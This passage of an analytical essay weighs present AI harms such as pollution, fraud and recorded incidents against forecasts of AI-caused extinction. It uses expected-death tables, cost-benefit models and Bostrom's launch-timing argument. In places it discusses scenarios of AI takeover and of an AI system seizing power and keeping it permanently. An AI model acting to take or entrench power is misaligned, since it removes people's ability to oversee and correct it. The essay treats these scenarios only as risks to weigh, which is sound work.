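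The harm from data centre pollution is harder to measure, because doctors cannot attribute an individual death to a data centre. Researchers have to model how the pollution spreads, who breathes it and how much it raises their risk. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) describes two sources: the fossil-fuel power stations that supply the electricity and the on-site generators, which typically burn diesel. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) links the turbines at one site to a pollution hotspot that crossed a state border. Data centres are responsible for some small part of the deaths from outdoor air pollution, which were estimated at 93,886 in the United States in 2019 and 4.2 million worldwide.

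Recorded AI incidents are increasing, but the counts are a poor measure of the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects documented cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Before 2022, the yearly count had stayed below 100. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automatically scans news in many languages and reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. That month's count is higher than the database's total for all of 2025 because the two use different methods.

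Neither count adjusts for severity, so an embarrassing chatbot error can count as much as a death. The database relies on human editors and favours English-language media and prominent cases. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The rise could therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI, more interest from journalists, or all of these.

No total exists for the harm caused by AI discrimination. Stanford HAI's researchers found that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time. An audit can show that one hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but adding up such cases across all employers would require data that companies mostly keep private.

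Families have also sued chatbot makers over relatives' suicides. These cases could prove very important for product safety, but the number of lawsuits does not show how many deaths AI caused. The suits contain allegations, and even if a transcript shows that a chatbot encouraged someone to die, that person might have died without it. Lawsuits also miss deaths that relatives never connected to a chatbot.

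### The break-even

To compare these harms with the risk of extinction, we can convert each forecast into expected deaths per year. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, that is 240 million expected deaths, or about 3.1 million a year from 2022 to 2100. Present harms would have to kill that many people every year to match the risk of extinction. The table converts other median forecasts from the tournament in the same way, with the 2030 figures spread over eight years.

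| Forecast of extinction from AI | Probability | Expected deaths | Deaths per year to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 240 million | 3.1 million |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million | 390,000 |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, by 2100 | 0.24% | 19 million | 250,000 |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, by 2100 | 0.088% | 7 million | 90,000 |
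| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1,000 |

Including catastrophes that humanity survives would raise all of these thresholds. Even without including them, 390,000 deaths a year is more than a thousand a day, and the records contain no evidence that AI is killing people at that rate.

A deliberately high estimate of deaths from AI's air pollution makes the gap clearer. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* cites a study projecting that AI data centres could reach 1% of the world's electricity demand by 2030. If electricity generation caused every death from outdoor air pollution, and AI's share of those deaths equalled its share of electricity demand, AI would cause 42,000 deaths a year. The real figure should be well below this because traffic and industry cause many of the deaths, although generators near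 homes can do more damage than an average power station.

Comparing fraud with deaths requires an exchange rate between money and lives. One threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts implies a rate of $2.2 million per death, which makes $893 million of fraud equivalent to about 400 deaths. The top level of the Delphi study's scale implies $100,000 per death, which makes the same fraud equivalent to about 9,000 deaths. Using the lower rate therefore again favours the case that present harms outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

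Together, the generous figures for pollution and fraud come to 51,000 deaths a year. A 0.05% chance of extinction by 2100, or 1 in 2,000, would mean as many expected deaths per year. If AI fraud worldwide were ten times what Americans reported, the total would rise to about 131,000 a year and the matching probability to 0.13%. That is higher than the 0.088% estimate from the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, but a third of the median for all superforecasters.

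Anyone who thinks present harms cause more expected deaths over the century must therefore either reject most of these forecasts or believe that uncounted harms are very large. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecasts, which is a coherent position. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the public's second set of answers had a median of 1 in 30 million, which would imply only about three expected deaths a year, fewer than even the narrowest estimate of present harm.

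The answer also depends on the period considered. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2030 was so low that it implies only about a thousand expected deaths a year. Present harms may well exceed that, so a superforecaster could consistently consider AI's current products the larger danger this decade and extinction the larger danger over the century.

Present harms could grow, so comparing today's level with an average over 78 years may understate them. But suppose AI now causes 1,000 deaths a year and the number rises by 10% every year until 2100. The total would be about 17 million, little more than half of the 30 million expected deaths implied by the superforecasters' 0.38%. By 2100 AI would be killing about 1.5 million people a year, which few people would call a continuation of present harms.

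### What a death count leaves out

Most of the harms that Hanna and Bender list kill nobody, so they will almost certainly look small if we count only deaths. They matter in a comparison mainly because of how many people they affect. If the harm to each affected person were a thousandth as bad as a death, AI would have to affect 390 million people a year, or about one person in 20, to match the superforecasters' forecast, and about 3 billion to match the AI experts' forecast. Surveillance and false information could plausibly reach hundreds of millions of people, but nobody has measured whether they harm the typical person nearly that much.

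Some critics would object to using any exchange rate between present harms and catastrophe. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) calls for regulation within "a rights-based framework". On this approach, a person whom the police arrest because of a software error has a claim against them that is no weaker because someone else faces a larger danger. A government could accept every number in the table and still have a duty to stop wrongful arrests. This is a good reason to act on present harms whatever the risk of extinction, but it does not show that the risk is small. Nor does it show that governments can ignore the risk, because people also have a right not to be killed by a technology they never agreed to.

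A sum of harms also does not show who bears them. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* cites a July 2026 Reuters report which found that pollution from an unpermitted power project belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI fell hardest on Black communities. Extinction would kill everyone. If harm to people who are already badly off counts for more, present harms gain weight relative to extinction. But even on the generous total of 51,000 deaths, each would have to count for nearly eight times as much as a death in the superforecasters' forecast to reverse the comparison.

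Many people would rather prevent a certain loss than a small chance of a much larger one, even when the expected harm is the same. The evidence also differs in kind, because the FBI's figure is a record of what victims reported, while the 3% is a summary of opinions. But although present harm certainly exists, its size depends on assumptions about causation, and for discrimination nobody can offer even a range.

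Finally, these figures leave out AI's benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a dog whose owner saved it with a correct diagnosis from ChatGPT, and note that we would seldom hear about people hurt by a wrong one. Working out AI's net effect requires counting both benefits and harms. If AI already saves more lives than it takes, it currently reduces deaths overall, though that would not comfort the people it harms. The expected deaths in the table also leave out the lives that powerful AI might save by curing diseases or preventing a pandemic.

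### What worries AI researchers most

Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction can exaggerate how much they think about it. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question. A researcher read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows a selection.

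| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to public debate. The table supports them in one respect, because no single worry dominates and most of the common ones concern how people use AI. But fraud and environmental damage, two of the present harms with the best data, worried researchers even less than extinction did, and a low figure doesn't make those harms unimportant.

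Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the 4.0% for alignment and control and the 1.0% for human disempowerment gives at most 8.4%, since some answers may have fallen into more than one category. Karanam also found that few people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant, so their concerns may range from students cheating to engineered viruses.

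The question measures what comes to mind first, not how likely people think extinction is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening, so the result is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace, of AI Impacts, replies that O'Donovan's team left out about 20% of completed surveys and does not appear to report any effort to reduce bias in who responded. O'Donovan's team kept only surveys from people who clicked "yes" on a consent form, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

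Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (about 5% compared with 1%), and much less likely to worry about hype. Women were twice as likely as men to mention bias (8% compared with 4%). Overall, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Evidently, researchers can worry about present harms without thinking that AI does more harm than good.

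### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of extinction talk often say it distracts from present harms. Tim van Erven told Scientific American that people use vague ideas about extinction as a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Grace answered in the same article that the different concerns add up to a general reason to be careful. If van Erven is right, hearing a warning about extinction should make people pay less attention to present harms, whereas Grace's view implies that they should pay more.

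*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant was randomly assigned to see five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

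The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time. The next table shows how those ratings changed relative to the group that saw no headlines.

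| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (3,000 people) | +0.12 (4,800 people) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (3,000 people) | +0.07 (4,800 people) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (3,000 people) | +0.11 (4,800 people) |

Only one of the six results suggests that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. That result, a fall of 0.42 points, just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the increases, only the 0.18-point rise in the first experiment was clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they do not show that the warnings make people more concerned about present harms.

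Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Taken literally, this would mean they considered human extinction about as bad as biased software. A ten-point scale can't show that one harm is a million times larger than another, so people may have given high scores to anything serious. Such ratings are useful for tracking concern but not for calculating expected harm.

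Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right for public opinion, though participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from years of news coverage. Critics also worry about governments and research funders, which have to divide limited money and time between risks, whereas a person can be concerned about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

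*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and finds each step doubtful. Critics say that extinction talk increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear. Even if extinction talk did attract money to AI, critics would still have to show that this money reduced work on present harms. AI companies also have their own reasons to address everyday harms, which can damage their brands. These are fair demands for evidence, but policymakers may still be distracted even if no one has proved it.

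Campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. People find it difficult to connect extinction with their own lives, and many would rather not think about death. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, talking about present harms may be the more effective way to build support for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

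### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The comparison so far has treated present harms and extinction as separate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, did the same in a 2023 television interview, saying that his worries were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this division is a mistake because one kind of harm can lead to the other.

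Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that people cannot stop. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Similarly, a single car journey makes almost no difference to the climate, but greenhouse gas emissions add up, and the damage may become irreversible once they pass a threshold.

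When an AI error or attack disturbs one part of society, such as a market or a power grid, the effects can spread to other parts that rely on it, which can in turn make the original problem worse. Society ordinarily corrects itself, as when a central bank calms a financial panic. Kasirzadeh claims that repeated damage to trust, security and institutions makes society less able to do this, so that a shock it would once have absorbed becomes fatal.

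An invented scenario set in 2040 shows how this might happen. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then knock out power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments cannot restore order or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

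Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that shocks spread widely, but it is weak evidence that they become irreversible, since societies recovered from the pandemic. Connections can also let undamaged regions send food, equipment and expertise to damaged ones. Rodriguez's low estimates for extinction after a collapse are a further reason for doubt, although they did not cover permanent stagnation.

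The scenario also depends on more than the harms Hanna and Bender list. Wage theft and wrongful arrests may weaken trust, but the collapse begins with a cyberattack on three continents, which would be a major disaster in any society. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm could contribute to an existential catastrophe. The argument is most convincing for harms that make people less able to respond to a crisis, such as false information, insecure infrastructure and the loss of trust in governments.

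Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a simpler model would miss it. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share data and watch for signs that several problems are making one another worse, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The proposal would be useful even if collapse is very unlikely. But nobody has yet identified the thresholds regulators should watch for, or given a probability for the accumulative route. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), an earlier version of the idea, also left estimates of relative likelihood to later research.

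Even a very small increase in the risk of extinction from present harms would change the comparison. If these harms raised the chance of extinction by 2100 by 0.05 percentage points, they would add 4 million expected deaths, or about 51,000 a year, which equals the generous estimate for pollution and fraud. The main reason to reduce some present harms could then be that they help to cause a catastrophe.

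However, adding these deaths to the present harms while leaving them in the extinction forecasts would count them twice. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, and forecasters discussed wars and failing supply chains as well as superintelligent systems, so their 3% and 0.38% may already include some accumulative routes. Kasirzadeh's argument mostly changes how much of the risk we attribute to each cause. By itself, it is no reason to think the total is higher than forecasters estimated, unless they overlooked these routes.

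## Does extinction dominate expected harm if only people alive today count?

If we count only people alive today, extinction is bad solely because it kills them all. A disaster that kills half of humanity is then half as bad. Extinction can still account for most expected deaths, but only if it is likely enough compared with the disasters humanity survives.

### The split in expected deaths

Let e be the probability of extinction, c the probability of a global catastrophe that humanity survives, and m the average share of people such a catastrophe kills. Then

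extinction's share of expected deaths = e / (e + c × m)

Hadshar reports the AI experts' 2022 tournament medians for 2100, which give an e of 3% and a c of roughly 9% (12% minus 3%). If survivable catastrophes kill a quarter of humanity on average, they contribute 180 million expected deaths (9% × 25% × 8 billion) and extinction contributes 240 million, or 57% of the total. The table gives extinction's share for other values of m and for other groups, along with the break-even value of m, at which extinction accounts for exactly half of expected deaths.

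| Group | e | c | m = 10% | m = 25% | m = 50% | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 9% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 33% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.75% | 68% | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 0.24% | 2.76% | 47% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 1.732% | 34% | 17% | 9% | 5% |

Since m is above 10% by definition, extinction's share is at most 77% on the AI experts' medians, and it is below half for the best reciprocal scorers for any m in that range. Counting smaller disasters and everyday harms would reduce all of these shares further.

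Nobody has asked forecasters for m, but it can be roughly estimated from related forecasts. If the probability falls as a power law between the tournament's two thresholds, m is about 30% for both main groups. Greenblatt guessed that AI takeovers short of extinction would kill about 35% of people on average. Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. If 25% of catastrophes end in extinction, as the AI experts' medians imply, another 20% would kill at least 95% of people but not everyone, and m would have to be at least 33%. These figures come from different people answering different questions, but with any of them, extinction's share of expected harm is close to half for the AI experts and somewhat below half for the superforecasters.

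So extinction does not dominate expected deaths among people alive today. On the main medians, extinction and survivable disasters account for similar shares of those deaths, and a modest change in m can make either share the larger one. The formula counts only deaths, so it leaves out people who survive but are permanently disempowered.

### When the deaths happen

Many economists and governments discount the future, giving a harm less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 3% a year, a death in 2040 counts for 59% as much as a death in 2022, and a death in 2075 for 21%. If every disaster forecast for before 2050 happens in 2040 and every later one in 2075, and m is 25%, discounting cuts extinction's share from 46% to 37% on the superforecasters' medians. It cuts the share only from 57% to 55% on the AI experts' medians, because the superforecasters placed nearly all of their extinction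 risk after 2050, while the AI experts expected more of it sooner.

Counting only people alive today has a similar effect even without discounting, since most of them will have died of something else by the end of the century. If the average person has 40 years left and the same chance of dying every year, about 64% of the people alive in 2022 would still be alive in 2040, and 27% in 2075. With these weights, the superforecasters' share is 38%. A disaster in the 2090s would mostly kill people not yet born, whom these weights exclude.

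### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

Both dangers can be large even if expected harm is split evenly between them. Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies generally use about that figure for health and safety rules, according to a Stanford article on the economist Charles Jones (Gilson, 2026). By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to one person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person.

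Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They avoid appealing to future generations for two reasons. Many people do not believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The appeal would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in extinction risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices.

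Shulman and Thornley base their estimate of the danger on Ord's figures for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tournament's. With a world population of up to 9 billion, the average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is at least 5/9 of 1.85%. Allowing for people who die of other causes first lowers this slightly, to about 1%, which is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

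At $10 million per statistical life, reducing that danger by one hundredth would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in all. Shulman and Thornley list measures that might reduce the biological part, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, and safer laboratories.

The AI part of the 1% has the weakest support. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which AI takes control and most people live, so counting all of it as mass death may overstate the danger. The superforecasters' medians are much lower. With m at 25%, they imply that each person has about a 0.8% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2100, or 0.1% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Removing a hundredth of that 0.1% would be worth about $100 per American, or $34 billion in total, which would still justify substantial government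 spending if governments know how to achieve the reduction.

Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for the far future. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges, which would help civilisation recover after a disaster but do little for most people alive now. They suggest that governments fund these only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

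### How much of the economy?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates the best level of spending for people who care only about themselves. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%.

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. More spending lowers the risk, but with diminishing returns, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

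s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

Jones then lets effectiveness vary with spending. The baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of which people could in principle remove. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part.

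| Assumptions | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| People can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of them, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

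The higher percentages seem hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. Removing the 1% risk entirely is worth only $100,000 to each of them, and in the baseline this spending removes a third of it. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points. This reduction is about a twelfth of the 1% risk Jones assumes. With m at 25%, it is 13% of the risk per decade implied by the AI experts' medians and 81% of the risk implied by the superforecasters'. Someone who shares the experts' view could reasonably support spending on this scale, but someone who shares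 the superforecasters' view would need to believe that the money could remove most of the danger. Cheaper and better-targeted measures might still be worthwhile on the superforecasters' view.

Survivable disasters make up a large part of the risk in this test. Leaving them out would lower the AI experts' estimate of the risk per decade from 0.67% to 0.38%, and the spending would then have to remove 22% of the risk rather than 13%.

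### Economic growth against extinction

The calculations so far treat AI only as a danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained.

For the average American, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a gain of 10%, so it is worth taking. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their well-being, while being alive becomes more valuable. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

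How long people would choose to use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Under a second common assumption, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being is 6 now and can never reach 7, however rich people become. They would stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had accepted a total risk of 4%. If the AI carried a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should not use it at all under either assumption, because the risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption and the gain would still be 10%.

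Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. In the last column, success also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
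|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (the 7 − 1/c formula) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Money alone justifies only a small risk except under the first assumption, which Jones finds unappealing because it can make almost any gamble acceptable. Longer life justifies a much larger risk because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, so the case for accepting danger from AI depends mostly on medicine.

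Jones also notes that a poor person has more to gain from growth than a rich person, and so should accept more risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extends the model and finds that allowing for economic growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people who forgo AI would still get richer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

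In Jones's models, the certain death of 10% of people is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same chance of death. The formula for splitting expected deaths relies on the same equivalence. Jones observes that many people instinctively think extinction is worse, in which case they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Bostrom's case for existing people

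Bostrom did much to establish the idea that extinction matters mainly because of future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets those generations aside and asks when people alive today should want superintelligent AI. He concludes that they should often want it soon, even if the risk is high. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

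The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

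(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people an average of 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%, and if it gave them no extra years and no better quality of life, no risk would be worth taking.

Discounting matters almost as much, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that someone who faces a 50% risk that further research cannot reduce does best to launch immediately if future years are not discounted, and never to launch if they are discounted at 3%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, launching immediately would be best even with that discounting.

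Usually, however, people could wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months. Long delays are not worthwhile when safety improves very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk too little, or when it improves very quickly, because the risk is soon low enough to go ahead.

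Researchers may also learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until advanced AI exists, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban, and he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

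Bostrom notes that x, the risk in the formula, could be the expected share of humanity that dies, e + c × m, rather than the risk of extinction. The model therefore counts deaths from survivable and irreversible disasters equally against the benefits.

### Objections to the argument

Under this equivalence, a policy certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would score as well as a 97% chance of extinction. Most people would find that policy monstrous, partly because it involves deliberate killing, which a risky launch does not. But the example also shows that raising average life expectancy is not enough to make a gamble acceptable.

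In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. Unlike surgery, which a patient can decline, a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it.

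In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, readers argued that people alive today care about their children and about whether humanity continues, so an analysis based on their interests should include those wishes. One reader replied that falling birth rates and weak action on climate change suggest that most people care little about the distant future. Another pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments still spend far more on the present population. He described the present-focused view as one part of a more complex morality, not a view to adopt on its own.

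"Only people alive today count" can mean that only their deaths and well-being matter, as in the formula for expected deaths, or that all their preferences matter. On the second reading, extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, because many people also want humanity to go on. The division is close enough that even a modest extra weight could decide whether extinction makes up most of the expected harm. If people alive today considered extinction twice as bad as the deaths alone, its share of expected harm at m = 25% would rise from 57% to 73% on the AI experts' medians and from 46% to 63% on the superforecasters'.

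Another reader thought the comparison left out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. The technology that Bostrom expects to keep people alive for centuries could also keep them alive in servitude. Such outcomes would add to the harm that people alive today can expect, but a count of deaths or years of life would not include that harm.

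Several readers also asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it worth waiting longer, but thought this progress had been slow so far. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the highest risk worth taking in the simple model would fall from 97% to 86%, and with 3% discounting from 44% to 12%.

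## How much does counting future generations change the answer?

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he writes that most people believe the opposite. His reason is that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so almost all of civilisation's possible history is still to come.

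Parfit would be wrong if only people alive today counted, because the 99% war kills nearly all of them. Let V be the value of the lost future, in multiples of the present population. V = 1 means that all the people who would have lived later matter as much, in total, as the eight billion alive now. Going from peace to the 99% war then loses 0.99, and going from that war to extinction loses 0.01 + V. The second step is worse if V is above 0.98.

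Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the enormous loss of possible happiness. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to lie in the future. Extinction can therefore be far worse than a war that kills 99% of people, even to someone who doesn't add up lives. The calculations below use lives because they are easier to count.

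### How many people might live later?

Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a future in which one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), or a V of about 1.25 million. The philosopher Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that a war that killed everyone would be "something like a million times worse". Some estimates are far higher, including one of 10⁵² people mentioned in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*.

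Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider several possible futures in *The case for strong longtermism*. The table gives four of them, with the number of lives converted into V.

| Future | Lives | V |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
| The same, but with conscious digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 125 million |
| People settle the Solar System | 10²⁷ | About 10¹⁷ |
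| People settle the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | About 10²⁶ |

The largest future that anyone considers possible tends to determine the average number of future lives. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, which makes the contribution of smaller futures negligible. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also test their argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such speculation.

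Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism adds that effects on the far future, meaning everything after about the next hundred years, matter more than anything else about our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill respond to the objection that an action's effects fade or become unpredictable long before then. They argue that some conditions last once the world enters them, so anything that changes the odds of entering one this century has effects that do not fade. Extinction is the clearest case, but an AI system that had taken power could also keep it for as long as civilisation lasted, and so could a dictator who used AI to crush all opposition.

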